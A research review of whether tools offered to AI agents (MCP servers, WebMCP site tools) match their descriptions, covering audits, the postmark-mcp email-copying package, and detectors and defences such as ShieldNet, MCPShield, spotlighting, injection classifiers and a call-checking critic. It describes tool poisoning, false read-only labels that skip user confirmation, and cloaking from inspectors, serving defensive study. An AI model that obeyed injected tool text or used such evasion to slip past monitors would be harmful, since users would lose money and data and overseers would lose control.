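Researchers had compared descriptions with software behavior on Android phones a decade earlier. The comparison was easier there because an Android app must request permission to use sensitive features such as the microphone. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) checked whether an app's description gave any reason for the permissions the app requested.

Their software analyzed the grammar of each sentence and compared it with a list of actions and resources drawn from Android's documentation. A sentence about sharing yoga exercises with friends by email, for example, would explain why an app requested access to the user's contacts. The researchers tested the software on 9,953 sentences from 581 app descriptions, for three permissions: contacts, calendar and audio recording. On average, 82.8 percent of the sentences it picked out did explain a permission,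 and it found 81.5 percent of the explanations that human readers had found. A keyword search found about as many but wrongly flagged far more sentences. The software missed, for example, an invitation to blow out a virtual candle through the microphone, because nothing in the documentation connected blowing with recording.

WHYPER could detect whether a developer had explained why an app needed a permission, but Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that developers can lie and that their software doesn't try to detect it. The phone still enforces the permission, so an app without microphone access can't record. WebMCP's readOnlyHint is only a label and doesn't restrict what the function can do.

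*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) compared apps' descriptions with their code. Its system, CHABADA, is based on the idea that apps with similar descriptions should behave similarly. It sorted 22,521 Android apps into 32 groups by the topics of their descriptions, listed the sensitive phone functions that each app's code used, and ranked the apps by how unusual their use of these functions was for their group. A guide to London restaurants stood out because it retrieved the user's accounts and phone number, which it sent to an advertising service that the app's description didn't mention.

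The researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each group by hand. Of these 160 apps, they judged 42 (26 percent) malicious and 20 dubious, and found nothing wrong with the other 98. Because they chose the apps for being unusual, 26 percent is a poor estimate of the share of malicious apps in the whole store.

In a separate test, CHABADA flagged 56 percent of 172 known malicious apps, along with 16 percent of benign ones. Gorla (2015) later reported in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors* that it caught over 70 percent of new malware. At the 2014 false alarm rate of 16 percent, a store with 22,500 benign apps would have about 3,600 false alarms to investigate. The method also treats whatever most apps do as normal. Two poker games looked suspicious because, unlike many others in their group, they did not collect sensitive data.

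A similar comparison of shopping tools might flag a cart tool that places orders, if most cart tools don't and the auditor can see the code.

### How many MCP tools don't match their code

Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Their software gathers each tool's code, including the helper functions it calls, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then compares the code with the description twice, once to check whether they agree and once to check whether they conflict. If the two results contradict each other, the model is prompted a third time to decide.

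The researchers ask the model two questions, one about agreement and one about conflict, because its answer depends on the wording. In a set of 400 real tools that people had also checked, asking only about agreement found 47 percent of the mismatches. Asking only about conflict found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were wrong. Combining the questions found 97 percent, and 96 percent of the mismatches reported were correct.

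In the full collection, 17,030 tools had both a description and code to compare. The software found mismatches in 1,907 of them (11.2 percent), and 775 servers had at least one mismatched tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

The true rate of mismatches may be somewhat higher. People found five mismatches among the 200 hand-checked tools that the software had passed. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 400 in the full collection, and about 13 percent of the tools would be mismatched, although this estimate rests on only five cases. The 97 percent also looks better than it would in ordinary use, because the software had flagged half of the 400 hand-checked tools but only about one in nine overall.

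Many mismatches were much less serious than a secret purchase. The most common kind, at 35 percent, was a description that promised more than the code could do, which often just means a failed task. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of the mismatched tools, or just under 3 percent of all those checked. But the cart tool that places an order might instead count as having an undeclared or different function, so 3 percent isn't an upper limit for tools like it. These are some of the real cases:

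| What the description claims | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's own computer | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |

The last one is closest to the cart tool. An agent could reasonably call it before the user had decided, expecting her to have the final word.

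About 8 percent of the servers (183) accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches, and tools on the same server tended to have the same kind of problem. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their own habits and reuse code templates, which would explain this pattern without dishonesty.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had earlier audited 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read*, estimating how much of each server's functionality its documentation covered. (This is a different Li from the one who studied implicit tool poisoning.) Estimated coverage was below 80 percent for 1,393 servers (13.6 percent), and below 40 percent for 314 of those.

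This 13.6 percent is a share of servers, so it doesn't confirm the 11.2 percent figure, which is a share of tools. Li and colleagues also used README files and similar documents, which people read before installing a server, rather than the descriptions that agents receive. One of their examples is longport-mcp, a server for a financial trading service, whose documentation doesn't mention its functions for submitting and canceling orders. A person could install it without knowing that it can trade, but an agent offered a tool named submit_order would probably understand what the tool does.

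Li and colleagues ignored features that were described in the documentation but missing from the code, which was the most common mismatch in the later audit. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li's method and tested it on 197 human-confirmed mismatches, it found 90 of them.

Audit results depend heavily on the scanning software. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a Cisco scanner on 100 servers to check whether each tool's code matched its description. It reported two problems, both false alarms. If those servers resembled the ones in Shi and colleagues' audit, about 35 would have had a mismatched tool. The scanner may have checked for a narrower kind of mismatch, or it may have missed many.

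### Untrue safety labels

A smaller audit, *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on annotations. It sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry and looked for destructive tools, defined broadly as tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

The researchers paired 269 such tools with 41 applications and software kits that connect to MCP servers. In 5.4 percent of the pairs, after weighting, the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive and its server did not request confirmation of the call. Including destructive tools that their search had initially missed raised the share to at least 10.6 percent.

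Some of these labels may be honest, since a developer could reasonably think that sending a message destroys nothing. Language models had classified the tools, and two people who checked a sample disagreed with the models about whether 5 of 56 tools were destructive. In all five cases, they considered the action reversible or harmless.

The laboratory tests did not show whether an untrue label can remove a confirmation, and Yao and colleagues partly answer this as well. They read the applications' code and found that Microsoft's VS Code editor skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, a programming agent, also relies on annotations when deciding whether to ask. A false label could therefore remove the user's chance to refuse in either program. Of the 41 applications and kits, 32 had no approval step by default, so there was no confirmation for a false label to remove.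 These programs connect to MCP servers, and a browser that supports WebMCP may treat labels differently.

### Carelessness, malice and the postmark-mcp case

None of these audits counts malicious tools. Shi and colleagues deliberately record mismatches regardless of the tool author's intent. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 servers and reports 3,449 cases in which a description misstated the meaning of one of a tool's inputs. The researchers attribute these to developers who write the code first and treat the description as an afterthought. That explanation is plausible for a mislabeled input, but the code alone rarely proves it.

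The motive was much clearer in September 2025, when the security company Koi exposed postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with the username "phanpak" had uploaded it to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, on September 15. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own services were unaffected, The Stack reported.

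Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the malicious change to that version.

Koi's figure of thousands upon thousands of stolen emails was not a count. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, which doesn't show how many people used the malicious version or how much email they sent with it. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but anyone who had installed it still had to remove it and replace any passwords or keys that might have leaked.

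Koi reported no other change in version 1.0.16, so the tool's description presumably stayed the same. The description had been accurate but became misleading because it didn't mention the extra recipient. Software that only checked for changes to the description would not have detected the problem. The package was public, so an auditor could have found the added line by comparing the description with the new code, but an auditor who checked version 1.0.15 would have been right to pass it.

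CHABADA's approach would probably have missed the change as well. An email tool is supposed to send email, and the malicious version used the same ability as the honest one but differed in where it sent the email.

### Accurate descriptions and harmful combinations

Zha and colleagues used the Cisco scanner in a side test. They mainly studied harm that arises when an agent uses several tools in succession, and they assumed that the servers were honest and that an outsider was trying to misuse them. Their own software examined 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools. It checked for dangerous operations within single tools and for ways one tool's output or effects could make another tool dangerous.

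The software produced 27,123 reports of suspected problems, of which 8,422 involved combinations of tools. Some of the reports may share an underlying cause. To see how many problems were real, the researchers tried to reproduce the effects predicted in the 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers, using an isolated test environment. They succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 combinations. When they ran only the final tool from each of those 19 combinations, the harmful effect never occurred.

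In one case study, ordinary tools for operating a browser could disclose a file when used together. Checking each tool's description against its code would not necessarily reveal this, because every description could be accurate. The danger depends on what the agent does with one tool after using another.

The 19 confirmed combinations came from nine of the 100 servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), an earlier study of one kind of harmful combination, found that 370 of 1,360 servers had at least one tool that could form part of it, but only two had tools for every part.

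Websites could have the same problem. A shop might offer one tool that retrieves the customer's saved address and another that posts a public product review. Even if both descriptions were true, an agent could publish the address by passing text from the first tool to the second. Zha and colleagues looked only for combinations within a single server. An agent that also has tools from another site, or from the user's email, can combine them in ways that an auditor of one shop cannot list.

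### Functions on a site's own servers

All of these audits cover MCP servers, so their percentages are not estimates of how many websites offer falsely described WebMCP tools. The audits also depend on access to source code, which companies generally don't publish for the servers behind their websites.

Part of a WebMCP tool runs in the visitor's browser, so an auditor can read the page's script and see what information the tool sends and where. That would often be enough to catch a third-party script that sends a customer's address to an unrelated company. It is much less useful against a dishonest shop, whose cart tool could forward the request to the shop's own server, as the honest booking tool does.

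Remote MCP servers pose the same difficulty. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) includes a July 2026 census of the annotations on 98,291 tools from such servers. The annotations marked only 3.1 percent of the tools as destructive. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they know what the tools' authors claim but not how many of the other tools are also destructive.

Even where code is public, the running server may use a different version, or may have disappeared by the time an audit is finished. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes repeated searches for live MCP servers in July. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later. Registries can also list servers that nobody uses. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 67,057 servers in several registries, and included only registries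 that accept submissions from users. A percentage of registry entries gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a server that handles thousands of requests a day.

A count of WebMCP sites would need similar care. Shopify supplies the same ten tools to every standard storefront, so one wrong description could count as an error on each of those sites, while a correct one could make the whole web look more accurate than it is. In the July census, for example, 52.8 percent of all tools were marked read-only but also had the label for destructive changes filled in, although that label means nothing for a read-only tool. Excluding the largest publisher lowered the share to 26.0 percent.

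An auditor would have to report both how many sites displayed mistakes and how many separate authors made them. To cover functions that run on the sites' own servers, the auditor would also have to run the tools and check what changed.

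## Testing what a tool does by running it

An auditor who cannot see a shop's server code can still call the shop's tool and check what changes. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommended that companies adopting new tools run each one in isolation and watch for unexpected network calls and file access. Large studies have often relied on reading code instead. Two of the earlier studies that *Exposed by Design* compares covered 39,884 and 1,899 code repositories this way.

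Running a tool can also correct mistakes made in reading its code, so Zha and colleagues tried to reproduce a sample of their software's reports.

### A test of the cart tool

Suppose an auditor wants to test the cart tool that secretly places an order. She might proceed like this:

1. She lists the declared effects before running anything. According to its metadata, the tool returns the cart total and changes nothing.
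2. She sets up a browser that has no access to her own accounts or files, and logs in to the shop as a test customer. The customer has one item in her cart, a payment card with a low limit, and an email address that the auditor has used nowhere else.
3. She records the cart, the order history, the saved details and the card balance.
4. She opens the page without calling the tool and records its network requests, because many shop pages contact analytics and advertising companies anyway.
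5. She calls the tool and records its result, any change to the page, and every network request, including what data it carried and where it went.
6. She checks the accounts, the inbox and the card again, both immediately and some weeks later, and compares every change with the declared effects.

The unique email address serves as marked test data. If another company starts sending advertisements to that address, the shop or a script on its page has probably passed it on.

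In this invented example, the cart contains a $40 kettle:

| Where the auditor looks | What she finds after the call | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's result | Total of $40 | Yes |
| Visible page | No change | Yes |
| Network traffic | One request to the shop's own server | Yes, in effect |
| Order history | One new order | No |
| Test card | A charge of $40 | No |
| Inbox | An order confirmation | No |

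The first three rows would look the same for an honest cart tool. The purchase appears only in the customer's accounts, so the tool would have passed a test that recorded just the page and its network traffic. Detecting the purchase also costs money, because the auditor has bought a kettle.

### MCPShield

In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated much of this for MCP servers. Their software sits between an agent and a server. Before the agent uses the server, a language model generates inputs for the server's tools, by default four sets for each tool, without using real user data. The software calls the tools with these inputs, and the model judges whether each result fits the tool's description. If the model rejects too many results, the software blocks the server.

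The software also checks the agent's real calls. It runs each tool in an isolated environment that permits access only to certain files and network addresses, and the model reviews what the tool did. After several calls, the model starts comparing the tool's recent behavior with its earlier behavior. It is instructed not to treat a change as malicious in itself, which is sensible because honest developers often update their tools.

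The researchers tested MCPShield with six models and 76 malicious servers. On average, the agents resisted 10.05 percent of the attacks without MCPShield and 95.30 percent with it. When a server changed after approval, calling the tools in advance stopped only 2 to 55 percent of the attacks, depending on the model. The complete system, which includes the later checks, stopped 79 to 98 percent.

False alarms also depended on the model. MCPShield wrongly flagged 2.35 percent of honest servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29.41 percent with Qwen3-235B. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 honest servers, each checked five times. If so, the lower rate represents two mistakes in 85 checks, which is too few to estimate such a low rate precisely.

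MCPShield would probably miss the dishonest cart tool. The advance test shows the model the tool's result, which is a correct total. The later checks record what happens on the computer where the tool runs, but the purchase happens on the shop's server. Zhou and colleagues designed the system for servers that users run themselves, and they leave remote servers and attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

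Testing a tool in advance is also riskier on a website, where a trial call to the cart tool in the user's own session would place a real order for her. Someone would have to test it with a separate account. The trial calls also used roughly 10 to 100 times as much text processing as the server's normal operation, which may be acceptable for a server that an agent uses every day but not for a shop it visits once.

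### ShieldNet

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, tested tools whose metadata give nothing away. They define a harmful tool *t* by comparing it with an honest original *t*₀:

I(t) = I(t₀), and O(t, x) = O(t₀, x) for every input x.

I stands for everything the agent can read about the tool in advance, and O for the tool's output. The two tools have the same I and O, but the harmful one also does something in secret. The cart tool fits this definition if an honest version would have returned the same total.

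The researchers hid 29 kinds of attack, such as sending data to an outsider, in tools on 139 real MCP servers. This produced 24,756 harmful versions to compare with 1,224 honest cases. In one example, a clock tool returned the right time but also copied the settings of a device on the local network.

ShieldNet decrypts the network traffic that a tool produces and converts it into a list of events, such as web requests and address lookups. A small language model, trained on examples of harmless and harmful traffic, then classifies the list without access to the tool's description. The table compares ShieldNet with some of the other detectors in the study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful tools caught and the share of harmless tools passed, so a detector that flags everything scores 50 percent.

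| Detector | What it examined | Honest tools wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | Tool metadata | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 28.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 26.5% | 78.0% |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 2.2% | 98.7% |

The first two detectors had little chance of doing better, because the researchers had deliberately left no evidence in the metadata or outputs. The large general models detected many attacks in the traffic but often flagged routine communication between machines as an attack. ShieldNet's model had been trained on ordinary agent traffic.

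It also did well on unfamiliar servers. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109, some of them in categories missing from the training set. In those categories it wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of honest tools. It also detected most cases of three kinds of attack that they had left out of its training.

ShieldNet wrongly flagged 22 tools, most of which had a legitimate reason to exchange data with outside services, including advertising and social media companies. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving the detector a list of the services that each server is expected to contact. Somebody would have to write and maintain these lists for shopping sites, which use many such services, and a dishonest site owner could write a misleading one.

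ShieldNet covers tools that run on the user's computer and attacks visible in network traffic, so it excludes remote servers and purely local damage, such as a deleted file. The test attacks took effect on every call, and the researchers left delayed or conditional attacks to future work.

A similar monitor in a browser might catch a third-party script that sent a shopper's address to an unrelated company. It would be less useful for stopping a purchase, even if it could recognize one. When ShieldNet monitored tools live, its alerts came an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack had finished. By then, the cart tool would have placed the order.

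### What a test can miss

The auditor can read the request that the cart tool sends to the shop's server, but the shop decides how its server responds. The server may place an order even if the request's address refers only to a total.

The auditor therefore has to look for the effect itself. The order history also comes from the shop, and a dishonest owner could leave the order out. A card statement or a delivered parcel is better evidence because it comes from someone else. Some effects leave no trace outside the shop, for example when it adds a shopper's pregnancy status to an internal profile.

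Other effects appear only later. A tool might start a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after a month, by which time an auditor who watched for a week has already passed it. A marked email address can reveal a sale of personal data only if a buyer uses the address. An auditor who waits longer catches more of these cases but delivers the verdict later, and the site may have changed the tool by then.

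*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, lists clients' lack of a built-in way to check that a tool still behaves as it did when they approved it. The problem is at least as hard on the web, where a shop can change its server without altering anything the browser receives. A test result therefore needs a date, and a tool that passed may be worth testing again a few months later.

One call also tests the tool in only one situation. The cart tool might charge customers who have a saved card and show everyone else the total. An auditor would have to test several kinds of customer, and could still miss the combination of conditions that triggers the charge.

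### When inspectors see a different site

A dishonest owner may also try to show inspectors a harmless version of the site. Researchers have measured how well this works for phishing sites, which browsers block after an anti-phishing organization identifies them.

In 2018, Oest, Safaei and colleagues, in *PhishFarm*, ran a large experiment with 2,380 phishing sites that they had built themselves and that harmed nobody. They reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organizations and recorded whether and when browsers blocked them. Hiding the phishing page from likely inspectors reduced the chance of blocking by more than 55 percent on average. Slides from a talk at SecWeb include the comparison with sites that hid nothing:

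| | Hid the phishing page | Showed it to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in any browser | 23.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time until blocking | 238 minutes | 126 minutes |

The comparison is strong evidence that hiding helped sites escape blocking, since the researchers controlled the sites and reported results for both disguised and undisguised ones. Other factors also contributed, because about half of the undisguised sites escaped blocking too.

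In *CrawlPhish*, Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021) examined 112,005 known phishing sites and found that 31.3 percent used code to hide the phishing content from some visitors. The share rose from about 23 percent in 2018 to 34 percent in 2019. These figures cover only hiding by code that runs in the visitor's browser, and the researchers may have missed sites whose servers hid the phishing content from them.

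They then built 150 test sites and reported them to the main anti-phishing organizations. After seven days, Microsoft Edge had blocked 21 of them, and Chrome and Opera had blocked none. Edge blocked the 21 sites because it mistook their disguised code for malware, not because it found the hidden pages. The experiment had no undisguised sites for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the inspectors' failure was due to hiding.

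Detection can improve once researchers report what they find. In *PhishLang* (2024), Google's protection service recognized 35 percent of a group of phishing pages that used scripts to avoid detection, and at least 70 percent after the researchers reported the pages. The higher figure partly reflects those reports, so it does not show that Google would catch new pages as often.

The phishing figures do not show how many deceptive shops would give an auditor's test account an honest cart tool. A phishing site can disappear after a few days, but a shop has to keep serving customers and collecting their payments. Complaints and refund requests could expose the deception even if every formal inspection missed it.

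A difference between two visits does not prove deception, because honest shops also block some automated visitors, test new designs on part of their audience and change prices. Auditors could compare their results with records from volunteers who had shopped there as ordinary customers, since an owner who showed every customer what inspectors see would have to give up the deception. But those records would contain purchases and addresses, which many people would not want to share.

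### How to score a detector

Detectors miss some deceptive tools and raise false alarms about some honest ones. A single score can hide either kind of error, especially when the test set contains a far higher proportion of deceptive tools than would be found in actual use.

About 95 percent of the cases in the ShieldNet study were harmful. One older intrusion detector flagged every tool, harmful or not, and still scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, a common measure that combines the share of harmful tools caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Its balanced accuracy was only 50 percent, which is why Yuan and colleagues report both measures.

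The next example is invented. Suppose that 1 tool in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 percent of deceptive tools but also flags 2 percent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 tools:

| | Deceptive tools | Honest tools |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 |

The detector raises 2,093 alarms, of which 95, or about 4.5 percent, are correct. The rest flag accurately described tools. If the browser showed every alarm to users, they might soon learn to ignore the alarms, as people in the phishing experiments did with familiar warnings.

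ShieldNet would have the same problem. It caught about 99.6 percent of the harmful tools in its test set, and nearly all of its alarms were correct because the set contained few honest tools. If 1 tool in 1,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A second, more thorough test could help. If it had the same error rates as the invented detector and the two made mistakes independently, about 69 percent of the tools that both flagged would be deceptive. In practice, both might well wrongly flag the same honest but confusing tool.

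The share of alarms that are correct also depends on what counts as deceptive. If every mismatch counted, and mismatches were as common as the 11.2 percent in Shi and colleagues' audit of MCP tools, about 86 percent of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct. But many of those alarms would be about careless developers whose tools do no serious harm.

A detector's score should reflect what kinds of behavior it missed as well as how many instances. Missing five secret purchases is worse than missing ten undeclared reports to an analytics company. Researchers could report misses separately for lost money, deleted data and disclosed personal information. A single weighted total would be more convenient, but it would require someone to judge how many leaked addresses are as bad as one unwanted order.

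The test set should include unfamiliar sites, and these need to differ from the training sites in more than their web addresses. Zhang and colleagues sorted the code that phishing sites used to hide their content into 1,128 groups, and a fifth of the groups accounted for about three-quarters of the sites. If copies of the same code appear in both the training and the test set, the detector may only be recognizing code it was trained on. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) describes software that groups phishing pages by the ready-made kit used to build them, with 97 percent accuracy. Researchers could use a similar method to keep all the tools by one author, or from one supplier such as Shopify, in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

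The honest tools in the test set should also be hard to classify. If all the honest descriptions were precise, a detector might learn to treat every vague description as deceptive and still score well. Useful controls would include finalizeCart, whose honest developer chose an ambiguous name, and a tool whose description went out of date after a redesign. An auditor should report the mismatch in the second case, but a detector of deliberate deception should not flag it.

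ShieldNet's honest tools were unmodified versions from real servers. If they resembled the ones Shi and colleagues audited, roughly one in nine had an inaccurate description. That does not invalidate the results, since ShieldNet looks for harmful traffic, but its scores show little about how well it would detect false descriptions.

### Missing cases in current test platforms

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one of the largest test platforms for agents, the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. It has more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and eBay. Of the 6,682 tasks in its benchmark, 2,806 are ordinary, and in the other 3,876 someone attacks the agent or tries to misuse it.

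DTap has much of what a test of false descriptions would need. Its tools have the same names, descriptions and inputs as the real services' tools or widely used substitutes. After a task, the software checks the state of the simulated service, for instance whether the simulated PayPal has processed an unauthorized payment, so it could detect an order that was missing from a tool's result.

None of the attacks that Chen and colleagues describe changes what a tool does while leaving its text alone. Their tool attacks add text to a tool's description or rewrite it. The closest case is a compromised "skill", a packaged set of instructions for the agent, which contains a hidden destructive command. Even there, the researchers placed the command in material supplied to the agent.

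In DTap's results, agents were relatively resistant in the payment, shopping and travel services, where they often ignored obvious injected instructions in tool descriptions. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to the dishonest cart tool, which contains no such instructions.

Google's testing advice also focuses on the agent. Chrome for Developers recommends Promptfoo, a set of testing tools, to check agents for injected instructions and data leaks, and two other programs to examine an agent's behavior over longer tasks. It does not specifically recommend testing whether a tool's behavior matches its description.

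Such cases do exist for MCP. Yuan and colleagues' collection consists of them, and Hu and colleagues also added harmful code to thousands of real tools. But these collections are for testing detectors on MCP tools, and Yuan and colleagues' attacks resemble network break-ins more than dishonest shopping.

The hijacking tests in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* come closest to this kind of testing on web pages, but the researchers did not test whether a detector could tell that a tool's behavior was wrong.

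A sound benchmark for websites could begin with simulated shops like DTap's, in which the researchers control the server and know exactly what each call did. It would need:

- **Matched tools.** Each deceptive tool should have an honest twin with the same name, description, schema, annotations and visible result. Other pairs should keep the function the same and change only the description, so that researchers can tell which difference a detector noticed.
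- **Effects on the server.** Some tools should place orders, start subscriptions or disclose personal details through requests that look like those of their honest twins.
- **Repeated visits.** Some effects should appear later, some tools should change between visits, and some sites should behave differently during an inspection.
- **Honest complications.** The shops should also have vague descriptions, outdated ones, third-party scripts and ordinary differences between visitors.
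- **Separate attackers.** In some cases the shop's owner should be dishonest, and in others a third-party script should deceive both the shop and its customers.

The researchers should run part of the benchmark in browsers with built-in WebMCP support, because a software stand-in may give the agent or the detector different information. They should also publish the numbers of correct and false alarms for each kind of case. Anyone who later has a better estimate of how common deceptive tools are could then recalculate how many alarms would be correct.

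## Trials of defences that inspect descriptions and planned calls

A shopper's agent has to decide within seconds whether to call a shop's tool, which leaves no time for an auditor to test it. Developers have therefore looked for ways to inspect a page's text and an agent's planned calls. Chrome for Developers advises people who build agents to mark outside text as data, scan it with a classifier, and have a second model compare each planned call with the user's request. Researchers have mostly tested such defences against injected instructions, so the results may not hold for false descriptions that contain no injected instructions.

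### Marking outside text as data

Chrome's guidance describes a method called "spotlighting", in which the agent's software puts tags around text from the website or converts it to Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. The model has standing instructions to treat the marked text as information and not to obey any commands in it. Tags add almost no overhead, but Chrome considers them suitable only for low risks. Base64 is more robust but makes the text about a third longer. The guidance gives no success rates for either.

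An annotation called untrustedContentHint lets a site warn that a tool's results may include text from outsiders, such as customer reviews. Chrome recommends marking the results of tools that have this hint. A dishonest site can omit the hint, so an agent would be safer marking every tool's results, as Chrome's sample instructions do.

Descriptions are harder to treat this way because the agent has to rely on them to choose a tool. A model that ignores every command in the cart tool's description will still rely on the description's claim that the tool shows a total.

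In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that audited MCP tools against their code) tried a simpler defense, which tells the agent to focus on each tool's main function and ignore injected text. They tested this and four other existing defenses on poisoned descriptions, using GPT-4o. The defenses helped somewhat, but the attacks still succeeded fairly often.

### Classifiers for injected instructions

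A classifier here sorts text into harmless text and injected instructions. Chrome advises developers to scan the page and its tool descriptions before the agent runs any tool, and the results afterwards. Some products combine several methods. *MCP-DPT* (2026), an overview of defenses for MCP, describes one, MCP-Guard, which searches for known patterns, then applies a trained detector, and asks a language model about uncertain cases.

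Google's browser agent also has a classifier, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The classifier checks every page the agent sees while the main model is planning, and it can stop an action based on text meant to mislead the model. Parker acknowledges that it cannot flag everything.

The largest recent test is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*. (This is a different Chen from the one behind DTap.) They collected 32,187 pages with injections that a working browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and added 6,488 from an earlier collection. Each attacked page has a clean copy, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing the topics or layouts that attackers prefer. These are the results for some of the detectors when they read the pages as HTML. The shares caught are calculated from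 the published accuracy and false alarm rates:

| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1% |

An agent that used GPT-6 Astra as its detector would raise between one and two false alarms, on average, for every ten harmless pages it opened. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task, did better and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. Its false alarm rate rose to between 6 and 7 percent when it read the same pages in two other text formats.

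BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, shows how large such an advantage can be. Liu tested 15 detectors, with each one's threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of the injections in a public test set that resembled its training material, but only 2.1 percent of those in the results of simulated tools for office work, banking and travel. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that looks like tool results, caught 82.2 percent of the injections in those tool results.

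False alarms also varied widely. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged a tool's message confirming a password change, and it would have interrupted about 60 percent of the simulated tasks when there was no attack. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on the kind of text the agent will read.

The way Chen and colleagues chose their pages is another limitation. They found candidates with an existing classifier and a list of suspicious patterns, then kept only pages that language models judged to contain an instruction meant to divert an agent. The collection therefore probably includes few attacks that these methods miss, and a false description without such an instruction would not have qualified.

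### A second model that checks the planned call

A model can recognize an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same attacked pages in two tests, one asking them to classify the pages and the other to use them for a task. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page in the classification test. This is a good reason to have one model do the task and another judge it.

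Google's second model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects the main model's proposed actions based on whether they serve the user's goal. According to Parker, the critic receives only information about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so injected text cannot reach it directly from the page. If the critic rejects an action, the main model has to plan again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

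Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the critic as part of auto browse, Chrome's task automation feature, and writes that it vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". Parker had presented it more cautiously as one layer among several. Neither gives a success rate or says how often the critic rejects actions that users want.

Chrome's guidance applies the idea to WebMCP. The critic compares the user's request with the function's name and the inputs the agent plans to send. It can also check whether the tool needs any personal information among those inputs.

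Shi and colleagues measured a similar defense, Tool-Guard, on the simulated tasks that Liu also used. One check tests whether the planned call fits the user's request and the steps so far. The other flags inputs of unclear origin, such as a payment recipient that came from neither the user nor an earlier result. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard separates that tool's description from the others and has the agent plan again, so that a poisoned description elsewhere can no longer affect how the agent uses the tool.

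With GPT-4o-mini, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 10.31 percent to zero. When the researchers repeated the experiment five times, the rate with the defence averaged 0.82 percent, so the zero was partly luck. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with the defence as without one.

A further experiment with GPT-4o measured what replanning adds. Without an attack, agents using the whole system completed 72 percent of tasks, while agents with only the checks completed 56 percent. Attacks succeeded about 2 percent of the time against both. The checks evidently blocked most of the attacks, and separating the descriptions kept the agent from abandoning legitimate work.

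However, a model that knows the user's request can still miss many injections. Liu also tested two small language models that saw the request along with each tool's result. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, they caught between 54 and 78 percent of the injections, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did.

Tool-Guard has another advantage in these tests because the poisoned descriptions steer the agent toward genuine tools with accurate names. If a user asks for a list of her bills and the agent plans to send money to a stranger, the payment tool's name shows that the call doesn't match the request. The name of the deceptively described cart tool doesn't reveal such a mismatch.

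### WebMCP-Phalanx

In August 2026, Lee and colleagues tested WebMCP-Phalanx on WebMCP tools. The system combines browser labels, text inspection and monitoring, and is meant to protect agents from a malicious third-party script on an otherwise legitimate page.

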